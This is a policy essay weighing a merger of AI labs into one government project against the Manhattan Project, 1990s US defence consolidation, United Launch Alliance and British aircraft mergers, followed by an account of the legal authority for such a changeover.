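In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. A committee of British physicists concluded in July that a bomb was feasible and might be ready within two years. Roosevelt proposed a joint effort in October, but Churchill did not reply until December, and the two programmes stayed separate. British officials worried about American security, although a Soviet spy in London had already passed the British committee's report to the Soviets.

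By the next summer the Americans had overtaken the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British programme, warned Churchill that its early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should use it to negotiate a merger quickly. He was too late. In December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to restrict what Britain could learn, the British stopped sending scientists in retaliation, and the Americans stopped sharing anything. British officials estimated that a bomb of their own would need 20,000 workers, half a million tons of steel and perhaps five years, so they tried again to negotiate with the Americans.

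AI labs could find themselves in Anderson's position. A lab gets the best terms while it has something the others lack, but that is also when it has the least reason to join.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reproduces the text. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. The American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Scientists in the same field would exchange information freely, but the committee would have to approve any exchange about building and running large plants.

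The merger started badly. Several British scientists arrived in America on the day of the signing but had to go home because nobody had agreed on rules for employing them, and negotiating those rules took until December. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, used the agreement's vague wording to limit what the British learned, and the joint committee met only eight times in two years. The British still made a real contribution, and four of them led groups at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs.

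Britain's right to consent is the closest historical precedent for giving allies a veto over a single AI project. Britain used it once, in July 1945, to approve the bombing of Japan. In November, President Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, agreed to replace it with a duty to consult and promised "full and effective cooperation". The next year Truman maintained that this covered only basic science, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department official Arneson. Congress then passed a law that ended technical cooperation. Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised, because he had kept the Quebec Agreement secret and someone had misfiled the American copy of a later promise to continue the partnership after the war.

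Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. The merger had combined two programmes for about three years, and they became separate again after it collapsed.

Uranium gave Britain more lasting influence than its vote did. Under a 1946 arrangement, Britain and the United States split new ore equally, and Britain accumulated more than it needed while the Americans ran short. According to Arneson, the United States reopened negotiations in 1947 partly to get that ore. Britain gave up most of its share and got a limited exchange of information in return. This supports MacAskill's idea of giving each founding country physical control over something the project needs, such as a piece of the encrypted model weights, because that is much harder to take away than a vote Congress has never approved.

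### Secrecy and the spies

Groves relied on *compartmentalisation*, which meant telling people only what they needed to know for their work. He also had investigators check employees' backgrounds, read mail and listen to phone calls. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes a network of 11 regional intelligence offices.

These measures kept the secret from Germany and Japan, according to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995), a US Energy Department history. They failed against the Soviet Union, which had heard about the Allies' plans in the autumn of 1941, before the project existed. Officials found Soviet contacts at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, but Groves's security forces caught no spies at Los Alamos, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015).

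One reason is that Groves put speed ahead of security. In 1943 he ordered his officers to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, "irrespective of the information which you have" about his communist associations. Oppenheimer thought scientists would solve problems faster if they could discuss their work across groups, and he persuaded Groves to allow this at Los Alamos. Compartmentalisation was therefore weakest in the laboratory that held the bomb designs.

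Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, began passing British atomic secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941. He later went to Los Alamos as a member of the British mission, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was not a security risk. The merger gave a spy in the smaller programme access to the larger one. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who also spied for the Soviet Union, worked in Canada under the joint arrangements and visited the Chicago laboratory several times.

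But historians have identified three other spies at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, all Americans whose access did not depend on the merger. Hall would probably have passed on what he knew about the plutonium bomb without it. But his information was less detailed than Fuchs's, and the Soviet authorities feared that the Americans might be feeding them false designs. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that having two sources gave the Soviets confidence in the design. Without the merger, they would have had less detailed information and less reason to trust it.

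A single AI project should therefore vet everyone to the same standard, including staff whom a partner lab or government has already cleared. Otherwise, its security would depend on the least careful partner.

The Manhattan Project kept secrets from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union. A Soviet agent reported details of the Quebec Agreement about two weeks after it was signed. The congressional committee responsible for atomic energy first heard a summary in May 1947. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight than about preventing espionage. Anyone who proposes a secret AI project should say which members of Congress would be told about it, and how much.

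### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about 49 months after the first American test. Its designers had copied the American plutonium bomb. Estimates of how much time espionage saved them vary:

- OSTI puts the saving from all the spies at 12 to 18 months or more.
- In 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that Fuchs alone had saved the Soviet Union between one and two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.
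- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs.

If the spies saved $m$ months, the American lead would have been $49+m$ months without them, and they removed $m/(49+m)$ of it.

| Time saved | Lead without spies | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55 months | 11% |
| 12 months | 61 months | 20% |
| 18 months | 67 months | 27% |
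| 24 months | 73 months | 33% |

Some historians doubt that anyone can estimate well how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. Wellerstein notes that Soviet scientists repeated the work independently and had to solve most of the problems of producing fissile material themselves. A stolen design saves time only if designing the bomb would otherwise have held up the first test. If plutonium takes four years to produce and a design takes three, stealing the design does not bring the test forward. Soviet plutonium production did run into trouble, and engineers had to close the first reactor for a year. But spies also passed on information about producing plutonium and separating uranium, which may have shortened the slowest part of the work.

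The historian David Holloway argues in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the Soviet Union had excellent physicists who could have built a bomb without intelligence from spies, though more slowly. A CIA review of a book about Fuchs goes too far in calling the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet infiltration.

Holloway's account also shows that a rival can know about a single project and still not respond fully until it sees the result. Stalin's government knew about the Manhattan Project for years, but the Soviet effort probably still had no more than about 1,000 people in early 1945. It became a crash programme two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, and by 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people. The war with Germany explains much of the delay, so this is weak evidence that China would ignore an American project until it succeeded.

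Stolen information also undermined American control of materials. The Americans and British had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. Separating uranium-235 from the Soviet Union's poorer ore was slow and expensive, but the ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the stolen design showed how to use plutonium in a bomb. Chip export controls could fail in the same way if stolen techniques let China train good models with fewer chips.

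### Several methods under one director

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a single project need not rely on one technical method. Nobody knew in 1942 which way of making fissile material would work, so Groves paid for several. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Y-12 plant separated uranium-235 with magnets, K-25 pushed uranium gas through fine barriers, and a third plant used heat. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium.

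No method of enriching uranium worked well enough alone. In 1945 the engineers connected the three plants, so that the heat plant enriched the uranium slightly, K-25 enriched it further and Y-12 brought it to bomb grade. By July they had enough for one bomb, which the Americans dropped on Hiroshima.

The heat method came from outside the project. Philip Abelson had developed it for the US Navy, which wanted nuclear power for submarines, and Groves's project had paid it little attention. Oppenheimer learned of Abelson's progress in 1944 and recommended the method to Groves, who had a plant built within months. If the project had absorbed the Navy's work in 1942 and cancelled it as a duplicate, Groves might not have had this option.

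Los Alamos also worked on two bomb designs. The simpler one used a gun to fire one piece of fissile material into another. The other, *implosion*, used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction started. The scientists hoped to use the gun design for both uranium and plutonium. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors releases too many stray neutrons, which would start the reaction before the two pieces came fully together. The bomb would blow itself apart with little force, so in July they abandoned the plutonium gun.

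Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which a small group had been studying since 1943. The laboratory tested an implosion bomb within a year, and the United States dropped another on Nagasaki. Without that group's early work, the plutonium from Hanford would have been useless for much longer.

The Manhattan Project could afford this variety because its budget grew enormously. Advocates of a merged AI project cannot claim the full benefits of both pooling and variety for the same chips. If the project put the chips of three equal labs into one training run, it would gain speed but lose the alternatives. If it ran three different programmes, each would have about as much computing power as one lab has today.

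A project can also pursue competing methods without having independent judgements about safety. The Manhattan Project's engineers disagreed about how to make fissile material, but they all worked for Groves, whose task was to deliver a bomb. When Teller, a physicist on the project, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, colleagues calculated that it would not. They were right, but because of secrecy, no independent group outside the project could check their calculations.

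### Why the work continued without a German bomb

The project began because the United States feared a German bomb. Roosevelt approved uranium research in 1939 because he thought the country could not risk letting Hitler alone have such a weapon, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010).

Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. Its programme had foundered by mid-1942 and never got beyond laboratory work, but the Americans had little reliable intelligence about it until late in the war, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that strongly suggested there would be no German bomb.

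Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944. He had joined because he feared a German bomb and saw no reason to stay once that danger had passed. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience before it finished. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

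Rotblat later wrote that many of the scientists who stayed wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, that some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and that others feared for their careers. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed up the work than after Germany surrendered.

The political leaders had found another target before the discovery in Strasbourg. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese" (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). They also rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb and seek international control. The project's cost added to the pressure. James Byrnes, who oversaw war production, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that Congress would investigate relentlessly if a project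 costing nearly $2 billion failed.

This is weaker evidence of blind momentum than it first appears, because the United States was still fighting Japan and its leaders could have continued in order to end that war quickly. A single AI project might stop more readily if the threat that justified it disappeared in peacetime. But nobody in the Manhattan Project had the job of reconsidering it when the German threat ended, and Rotblat could only resign.

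A law creating an AI project could name the conditions that justify it and require Congress to vote again if they change. For example, if the stated reason were that China was racing to superintelligence, the law could require a vote once intelligence agencies concluded that China was not. This would not guarantee that the project stopped, because Congress could adopt a new reason, as Roosevelt and Churchill did, but Congress would have to do so openly.

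### The second laboratory

After the war the government had a legal monopoly on nuclear weapons and one laboratory to design them, Los Alamos. Edward Teller thought it was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, and campaigned for a second laboratory to compete with it. Oppenheimer chaired the group of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the project. They opposed Teller, arguing that Los Alamos was making good progress and that another laboratory would draw away scarce talent.

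The Commission sided with its advisers at first. It changed its mind after the Air Force showed interest in sponsoring a second laboratory itself, and the laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

Early events supported Oppenheimer's view. Los Alamos exploded the first hydrogen device two months after Livermore opened, using work that had started long before. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, produced only tiny explosions, and the first left part of its steel tower standing.

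Livermore later proved its value as a competitor by designing a warhead small enough for the Polaris submarine missile, which entered service in 1960. Both laboratories had to compete for new weapons. Supporters also credit the rivalry with maintaining two groups of experts who could criticise each other's designs. This became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear test explosions and could no longer use them to settle disagreements.

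Critics blame the rivalry for encouraging more types of warhead and creating two institutions with an interest in continued testing. In 1957 Teller and Ernest Lawrence, Livermore's co-founder, urged President Eisenhower not to accept a test ban, because they hoped to develop weapons with less radioactive fallout. It is hard to say how much of the arms race to blame on the laboratories, because the military and the Soviet Union were also pushing for more weapons.

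Having a second laboratory also did not prevent serious errors at the first. In March 1954, a Los Alamos bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Castle Bravo test with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted six. Its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the yield. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Livermore could have helped only if its scientists had checked the calculation.

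Los Alamos and Livermore competed even though the University of California managed both and the same agency paid for them, which shows that teams inside a state monopoly can compete without separate owners. They competed mostly to build better weapons, so an AI project that wants its second team to look for safety faults would need to reward that directly.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

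The Manhattan Project had no customers, so it could isolate itself in New Mexico without losing any. A single AI project would inherit the labs' customers, including hospitals, software companies and hundreds of millions of users. If it cut them off for security, it would lose the revenue that now pays for much of the work. Even in wartime, the prospect of a market caused distrust. American officials suspected that Wallace Akers, who ran the British programme and came from the chemical company ICI, wanted to profit from American research, and they kept him off the joint technical committee.

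No private company had to give up a bomb business for the Manhattan Project. The government hired firms such as DuPont to build and run new plants, and they kept their other work. We can therefore learn little from the project about what happens when the government combines companies that have spent years competing and have their own investors, methods and loyalties. The closest parallel is the merger with the British bomb program, which involved two allied governments during a war.

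Physical resources also constrained bomb building much more than they constrain AI. A country with a complete bomb design still needed reactors, ore and a huge workforce to build a weapon. Chips are a bottleneck for AI, but a thief needs far fewer of them to run a stolen model than to train one. A single AI project could therefore lose a larger share of its lead to a theft on the scale of Fuchs's than the Manhattan Project did.

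The Manhattan Project moved quickly mainly because the United States started a serious effort, with much more money and higher priority. Advocates often mistakenly credit a merger, but there were no rival American bomb companies to merge. The army took over a modest research programme in 1942, and the United States had a bomb within three years. The planned cost in 1942 was $85 million, and by the end of the war the project had cost about $2 billion.

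Frontier AI has already received a surge of funding. The Manhattan Project's $2 billion would be roughly $35 billion today, a small fraction of Anthropic's long-term commitments, though those cover many years and include the cost of serving customers. Even so, a government project would find it hard to increase resources as sharply as the Manhattan Project did. An advocate who cites the precedent should separate the gains from new money, which could also go to separate labs, from the gains that only merging would bring.

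Opponents overuse Fuchs in much the same way. His case shows that a merger can let in a spy from a partner, but Hall, Greenglass and Seborer did not get in that way.

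## Test the claims against mergers in defence, aircraft and rocket launch

The Manhattan Project had no rival bomb companies to merge. In three later cases, established competitors in a strategic industry merged under government pressure or with government approval, so we can see what happened afterwards to prices, quality and new ideas. But all three industries were short of orders at the time, which makes it harder to separate the effects of merging from the effects of having fewer customers.

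### American defence contractors after the "Last Supper"

In 1993 the US defence secretary, Les Aspin, invited the heads of the largest defence contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. In WBUR's *The last supper* (2023), Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, recalls asking Aspin why they were there. Aspin replied that he would find out in about 15 minutes and probably wouldn't like it. Aspin's deputy, William Perry, then showed the guests that the shrinking defence budget could not support so many companies. Augustine named the evening the "Last Supper".

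Perry argued that two half-empty missile factories cost far more to run than one full one, and that the Pentagon paid the overheads of both through its contracts. He left the companies to decide who would merge with whom. He expected some to go out of business and said "we will stand by and watch it happen", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry*. But the Pentagon did offer to reimburse some of the costs of restructuring, which critics called "payoffs for layoffs", if officials expected a merger to save the government money or preserve a critical capability.

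The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of main aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5 in the 1990s. This often-quoted figure overstates how concentrated the industry is. The five largest contractors received 31.3% of contract spending in 2000, up from 21.7% in 1990, and the department's list of weapon suppliers includes companies outside the five, such as Huntington Ingalls for warships and Oshkosh for military trucks. The number of possible bidders for a particular weapon is more informative. Between 1990 and 1998, suppliers of tactical missiles fell from 13 to 3 and suppliers of fixed-wing aircraft from 8 to 3.

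Congress asked its audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check the promised savings. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) covers seven mergers that the Pentagon expected to save it a net $3.3 billion between 1993 and 2000. By 1998 the Pentagon estimated that it had saved $2.1 billion, which was on track to meet that forecast. The companies had spent $1.2 billion on restructuring and cut about 18,000 jobs, according to GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998).

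The auditors agreed that operating costs had fallen by hundreds of millions of dollars but could not tell how much this had lowered the prices the Pentagon paid. After one merger, for example, the Navy paid 1.9% less for the same test equipment. Neither the auditors nor the company could separate the merger's effect from that of other causes, such as workers getting quicker with practice.

Some savings also came too late to benefit the government. Companies took an average of 21 months after announcing a merger to include the savings in the rates they used to price contracts. During that time, the Pentagon awarded them more than 600 fixed-price contracts and contract changes, worth $3.9 billion. Pentagon auditors repeatedly told officials to include a *reopener clause*, which would have let the government reclaim its share of the savings later, but the officials rarely did.

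Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, used contract records from 1985 to 2001 to estimate the effects of the mergers themselves. By their estimate, a merger of two firms that each had 10% of a market raised the share of spending awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by seven percentage points. It also raised the share spent through *cost-plus* contracts, under which the government pays the contractor's costs and adds a fee, by five points. They found no significant rise in what the Pentagon paid. They attribute this to the Pentagon being the main, and sometimes only, customer, so a company that overcharged it would suffer in the next contract.

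There is less evidence about speed and new ideas. The Department of Defense warns that concentration can weaken suppliers' incentives to innovate, which is plausible but hard to measure. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025), by a former Pentagon adviser, traces the shortage of spare production capacity to much older choices. Contracts rewarded the lowest cost and did not require companies to keep spare capacity, while the government closed or sold its own plants.

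The government later became much more wary of defence mergers. In 1998 it opposed a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and the companies gave up. In 2022 Lockheed Martin dropped its purchase of Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued to stop it. But the government left the mergers of the 1990s in place, and the number of suppliers in some markets kept falling. Eight companies could build surface warships in 1990, five in 1998 and two in 2020. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think-tank, points out that newcomers face enormous costs. A new submarine builder would need a shipyard costing billions of dollars.

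### United Launch Alliance

In the 1990s the US Air Force paid for two new families of rockets, Lockheed Martin's Atlas V and Boeing's Delta IV. It had planned to choose one but kept both because forecasters expected commercial satellite companies to buy enough launches to support two suppliers. GAO's *Space Acquisitions* (2008) describes how that market collapsed. In 2005 the two companies announced a joint venture, the United Launch Alliance (ULA), to combine their government launch businesses. ULA began work in December 2006.

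Under a presidential directive, the United States had to maintain "assured access to space", which officials took to mean at least two independent suppliers of medium and heavy rockets. If a fault grounded one rocket, the other could still launch spy satellites. ULA kept both rockets but put them under one management, so the country still had a backup rocket without a second independent supplier.

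The Pentagon's main security argument was that merging would make launches more reliable, because one workforce that launched more often would make fewer mistakes and each rocket could adopt the other's improvements. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006) records that the agency alleged the merger would break competition law by creating a monopoly, but deferred to the Pentagon's judgement that the security benefits outweighed the harm to competition. The FTC required ULA to treat all satellite makers equally and guard their secrets from its two parent companies, under an officer appointed by the defence secretary, but it did nothing to replace the lost competition between the two launch businesses.

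SpaceX, which hoped to enter the market, objected to the merger. Its *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006) quotes a letter in which the Pentagon acknowledged that, on the most negative view, the merger would almost certainly bring higher long-run prices and less innovation. SpaceX asked the FTC to block the merger or at least make ULA disclose its full costs. It also wanted the Air Force to stop reserving launches for ULA years in advance. SpaceX had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the Pentagon did make that concession.

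GAO's *The Air Force's Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle Competitive Procurement* (2014) counts 50 government missions by ULA since 2006, with an extremely high rate of success. The merger is harder to credit for this, because the separate companies had also succeeded in all six of their launches by 2004, according to GAO's *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle*. If one launch in 20 failed, the chance of six successes in a row would be 74%, but the chance of 50 in a row would be only 8%. So ULA's record is good evidence that its rockets were reliable, but the earlier record is too short to show whether they had been any less reliable under separate owners.

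The two rockets could also fail for the same reason, because both used upper-stage engines from the same family. When one of these engines lost thrust on a Delta flight in October 2012, ULA held back an Atlas launch too while engineers investigated. The companies had chosen these engines before they merged, so staying separate would not have removed this shared weakness.

In 2010 officials forecast that launch prices would rise at an unsustainable rate. The Pentagon was in a weak position to argue because it had little insight into ULA's costs. It paid a fixed price for rockets but reimbursed the cost of engineers and launch sites under a separate contract, so it could not work out what a single launch cost. Spending tripled from $741 million in 2006 to $2.2 billion in 2013, but launches rose from 3 to 11, so spending per launch fell from about $247 million to $204 million. This comparison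 is rough because the money often pays for rockets that fly in later years.

Cheaper launches came from outside ULA. NASA paid SpaceX to develop a rocket that could take cargo to the space station, and the Falcon 9 first flew in 2010. The Air Force published rules for how new companies could qualify for military launches, and the Pentagon reserved up to 14 launches for competition. SpaceX sued in 2014 to open more launches to competition, qualified in 2015 and won its first competitive launch in 2016, when ULA did not bid. The Air Force said SpaceX's price was about 40% below ULA's. In 2025 the military divided its next 54 major launches among SpaceX (28), ULA (19) and Blue Origin (seven).

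In 2006, both the FTC and SpaceX were too pessimistic about competition. The FTC thought new companies were unlikely to undo the merger's harm, and SpaceX thought the merger would end any chance of competition. Competition did emerge, but it took more than nine years, and a government agency with a different need had to pay for much of SpaceX's early work.

### Britain's aircraft makers

In 1957 Britain's defence minister, Duncan Sandys, decided that missiles would replace most fighter aircraft and cancelled nearly all the new fighters in development. Too many companies were then competing for too few orders, so the government pushed them to merge by insisting that only a combined group could win one of the last big military orders, for the bomber that became the TSR-2. In 1960 Vickers, English Electric and Bristol merged their aircraft businesses into the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC).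 Hawker Siddeley bought several others, including de Havilland. Handley Page, which had built some of Britain's best-known bombers, stayed independent, won little government work and collapsed within ten years.

The merger did not save the TSR-2. Designers at Vickers in Surrey and English Electric in Lancashire had to design one aircraft together while their new employer was still being organised, and several government committees supervised the details. The aircraft first flew in September 1964, late and far over its original budget, and a new government cancelled it the following April. The divided team only partly explains the failure, because the air force had also asked for an aircraft Britain could hardly afford.

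The two groups did produce new aircraft. Hawker Siddeley's Harrier, which could take off vertically, entered service in 1969, although its designers had started work before the mergers. BAC built Concorde with France.

Britain's part in Airbus shows the value of having two companies. The British government withdrew from the European project in 1969, but Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a supplier and put its own money into designing the wings. Its main competitor, BAC, preferred to build a rival airliner, the Three-Eleven, which the government refused to fund in 1970. Britain still makes Airbus wings because Hawker Siddeley disagreed with both the government and BAC. A single company in 1969 might have backed the Three-Eleven and ended up with neither project.

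In 1977 a Labour government nationalised both groups, together with a smaller company, as British Aerospace. Supporters of nationalisation argued that an industry so dependent on public money should belong to the public. British Aerospace did reasonably well. It revived the BAe 146, a small airliner that Hawker Siddeley had shelved, and became a full partner in Airbus in 1979. The next government sold the state's shares in 1981 and 1985, but nobody recreated the two earlier groups.

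Britain has not developed a supersonic combat aircraft without foreign partners since the TSR-2. France, with a similar economy, kept developing them alone through the company Dassault, which suggests that high costs, the usual explanation, don't fully account for Britain's record. British governments cancelled projects more readily, and design teams lose their skills when they have nothing to design, whether or not their employers have merged.

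### Merging or falling demand

| | US defence contractors | United Launch Alliance | British aircraft makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given | Too many factories for the budget | More reliable launches at lower cost | Too few orders; later, dependence on public money |
| Method | Encouragement and reimbursed costs | Joint venture allowed on security grounds | Orders for merged groups; later, nationalisation |
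| Fewer suppliers | Missiles: 13 to 3 | 2 to 1 | Many to 2 main groups, then 1 |
| Cost | Operating costs fell; no clear change in prices | Price forecasts rose; a newcomer was about 40% cheaper | TSR-2 went far over budget |
| Quality and speed | No clear measure | Very few failures | TSR-2 late; later aircraft successful |
| New ideas | Effect disputed | Cheaper rockets came from a newcomer | Two groups made different bets until 1977 |
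| Ending | Mergers remain | Newcomer ended the monopoly | Privatised as one company |

The most common mistake with cases like these is to compare conditions before and after a merger and credit or blame the merger for the whole difference. In the launch programme, the Pentagon's estimate of the average cost of a launch rose 77% between 2002 and late 2003, and another 29% in 2004. Together, these increases would turn an estimate of $100 million into $228 million. ULA was not formed until two years later. A critic who compared prices in 2002 and 2010 would blame the monopoly for this increase, which came from the collapse of the commercial market.

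Advocates make the same mistake about savings. Lockheed credited its merger with Martin Marietta for cutting 1,153 support jobs at its missiles and space business in 1995, but before the merger it had forecast that the business would lose 849 jobs that year. If all 849 were support jobs, the merger accounted for 304 of the cuts, about a quarter. GAO calculated that the company might have overstated that year's savings by $170 million.

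Mullins argues that the American defence industry would have consolidated without the famous dinner. Between 1982 and 1987, while military spending was mostly still rising, the number of companies supplying important defence sectors fell by about two thirds because foreign competitors were taking their civilian customers. She cites research that links defence mergers more closely to mergers across the whole economy than to the Pentagon's budget. The Department of Defense leans towards the budget explanation, citing a study that found $10–11 billion of defence mergers a year when budgets were falling and $4.5 billion a year during the budget growth after 2001. On either explanation, the dinner mattered less than its reputation suggests.

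Carril and Duggan separated the causes better by comparing markets where the merging companies had overlapped heavily with markets where they had hardly overlapped, since both had gone through the same budget cuts. They also looked at the merger that the government stopped in 1998. If something other than merging had reduced competition, that merger would have had the same apparent effects as the ones that went ahead. It didn't, so the mergers probably caused the loss of competition. The finding that prices didn't rise is also fairly credible, so opponents of an AI merger should not cite the Last Supper as proof that consolidation makes governments pay more.

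### Fewer bidders and a captive buyer

The most reliable effect of the mergers in these cases is that the government had fewer alternatives. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in February 2026, it could still buy from other frontier labs. After a merger, it would have to settle any such dispute with its only supplier. The merged project would also be badly placed to refuse an improper request, because its survival would depend on one government.

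A single buyer also needs enough information to bargain. In 2007, while ULA was combining two workforces, the Pentagon reclassified the launch programme as having finished development, which removed the requirement to report on its costs and risks. The Air Force had also cut the programme's budget to reflect expected savings, which were based on preliminary figures. Officials did not start collecting the detailed cost data they needed until about 2011, and they negotiated a better contract in 2013. Even then, about 75% of the reimbursed costs were not broken down by launch.

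Before signing any agreement, a government that merges AI labs should therefore decide what the project must report, as the missing reopener clauses also suggest. For example, it could require separate records of the chips used for research, safety testing and serving customers. Without those records, officials could not tell whether the project was using its lead to work on safety or to build larger models.

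The Pentagon's buying power may not carry over to AI. The Pentagon could restrain prices because defence companies had nobody else to sell to. A merged AI project would have many other customers, and none of them could threaten to withhold its next contract. Regulators might have to set its prices, as the FTC expected for ULA. Governments could keep their bargaining power only if the project worked for nobody else.

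### Undoing a merger

Nobody split up any of these merged companies. Britain reversed the nationalisation within eight years, which shows that ownership is easier to change than structure. By the time a government regrets a merger, factories have closed and staff have moved, so the parts that would have to compete again may no longer exist. ULA, for instance, planned to reduce its operations from five locations to two.

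Governments can break up persistent monopolies. The United States made the telephone company AT&T give up its local networks in 1984, ten years after suing it. But officials are less likely to sue a project they created and depend on.

Whether a merger can be undone may decide whether it is worth trying. Suppose a merger has a 70% chance of gaining 10 points and a 30% chance of losing 30. On average it is worth 7 − 9, or −2 points. If the government could undo a bad merger early and limit the loss to 5 points, the average would be 7 − 1.5, or 5.5 points. An advocate who calls a merger an experiment is assuming it can be undone, and should explain how the government would do that.

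A merged AI project would be easier to split in one respect than a merged missile maker, because two successors could each receive a copy of the same model weights, whereas they could not both own the same factory. A government could divide the project's staff and chips between them, and they might compete within months. The second copy would also give thieves a second target, as the estimate of theft showed.

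The law could make a split more likely by having the project's monopoly expire after, say, three years unless Congress renewed it. It could also require the project to keep two complete teams, like the two weapons laboratories, so that each could become a separate lab.

### Leaving a way in

SpaceX could restore the competition that the ULA merger had removed because nothing stopped it from building rockets. It started with the small Falcon 1, which had one main engine, and then put nine engines of the same kind on the Falcon 9. It gained experience in parts of the market that ULA did not control.

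A single AI project would close that route by definition, which is the most important difference between an AI merger and the ULA case. A newcomer ended the ULA monopoly that some advocates cite as having turned out well. The government could keep some possibility of entry by letting other companies train models below a set limit, so that they kept their staff and skills. If the project went wrong, the government could license one of them to go further. The limit would need to rise over time, or the outsiders would fall too far behind to be useful.

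Newcomers can also become major competitors much faster in AI than in rocketry. SpaceX was founded in 2002 and qualified for major military launches 13 years later. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and was among the three leading Western labs within five years, though it could buy chips and computing from others instead of building factories. A ban on newcomers would therefore probably do more harm in AI than it would have in rocketry.

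### A shrinking industry and a growing one

These mergers were usually meant to remove unused capacity. AI labs are short of chips and experienced researchers, so merging them would free few idle buildings or workers. A merger could save the cost of training several similar models, but that is a different kind of saving, and the defence audits provide no evidence of its size.

Demand was also falling in these industries, so competition might have shrunk even without the mergers. If the launch market could support only one company, blocking ULA might have left the United States with one supplier anyway. Investors are still funding several AI labs, so a merger now would remove competitors that would probably have survived.

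The reasoning about practice does carry over to AI. A team that launches more rockets, or tests more models, should get better at it. The merged project would gain this benefit only if the same people did the testing and worked on more models than any single lab does now.

In a growing industry, people may also credit a merger with progress that would have happened anyway, whereas in a shrinking one they blame mergers for a decline that was already coming. Suppose competing labs would halve the price of a given task in a year, from $100 to $50, and a merged project cuts it to $60. The project's director could truthfully announce a 40% price cut, although customers would be paying 20% more than they would have without the merger. An assessor can guard against this by recording, before the merger, the prices, testing times and security that the separate labs are expected to reach.

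## Cost the changeover

After a merger law was signed, someone would still have to settle the legal authority, pay the owners, move the chips and model weights, keep the staff, and get everyone using the same software under one director before the project was working. Some of these steps can overlap, but the rest all depend on the legal authority, because nobody can direct a company without the legal right to run it.

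### What the government could order

The Defense Production Act of 1950, the law people mention most often, is weaker than they tend to assume. It lets the president put government orders first and, within limits, allocate scarce goods and services, lend suppliers money, or promise to buy from them. The original Act also let him requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A president could therefore tell a cloud company to serve a government project first, but the Act gives him no clear power to take its chips or to force OpenAI and Anthropic to merge. Congress also has to renew most of the Act every few years.

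In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have nonetheless used the Act to subsidise industries they favour by defining national defence ever more broadly.

The Act can also work as a threat. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a Washington Post report that in November 2026 Pentagon leaders discussed using it to make Nvidia reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Act offered no clear way to appoint him, but one official said it could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects. An unnamed Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place. A government that wanted a merger could threaten a reluctant lab in the same way, as the defence secretary did with Anthropic in February. The board might then agree to the merger,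 but it would start badly with the staff.

Taking over a company outright needs an act of Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do it. Congress could pass a compulsory purchase law, but the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which normally means the market price. Ackerman suggests giving the owners $20 and bus fare, but that would almost certainly fail in court. The government could not avoid paying by taking only the weights, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property.

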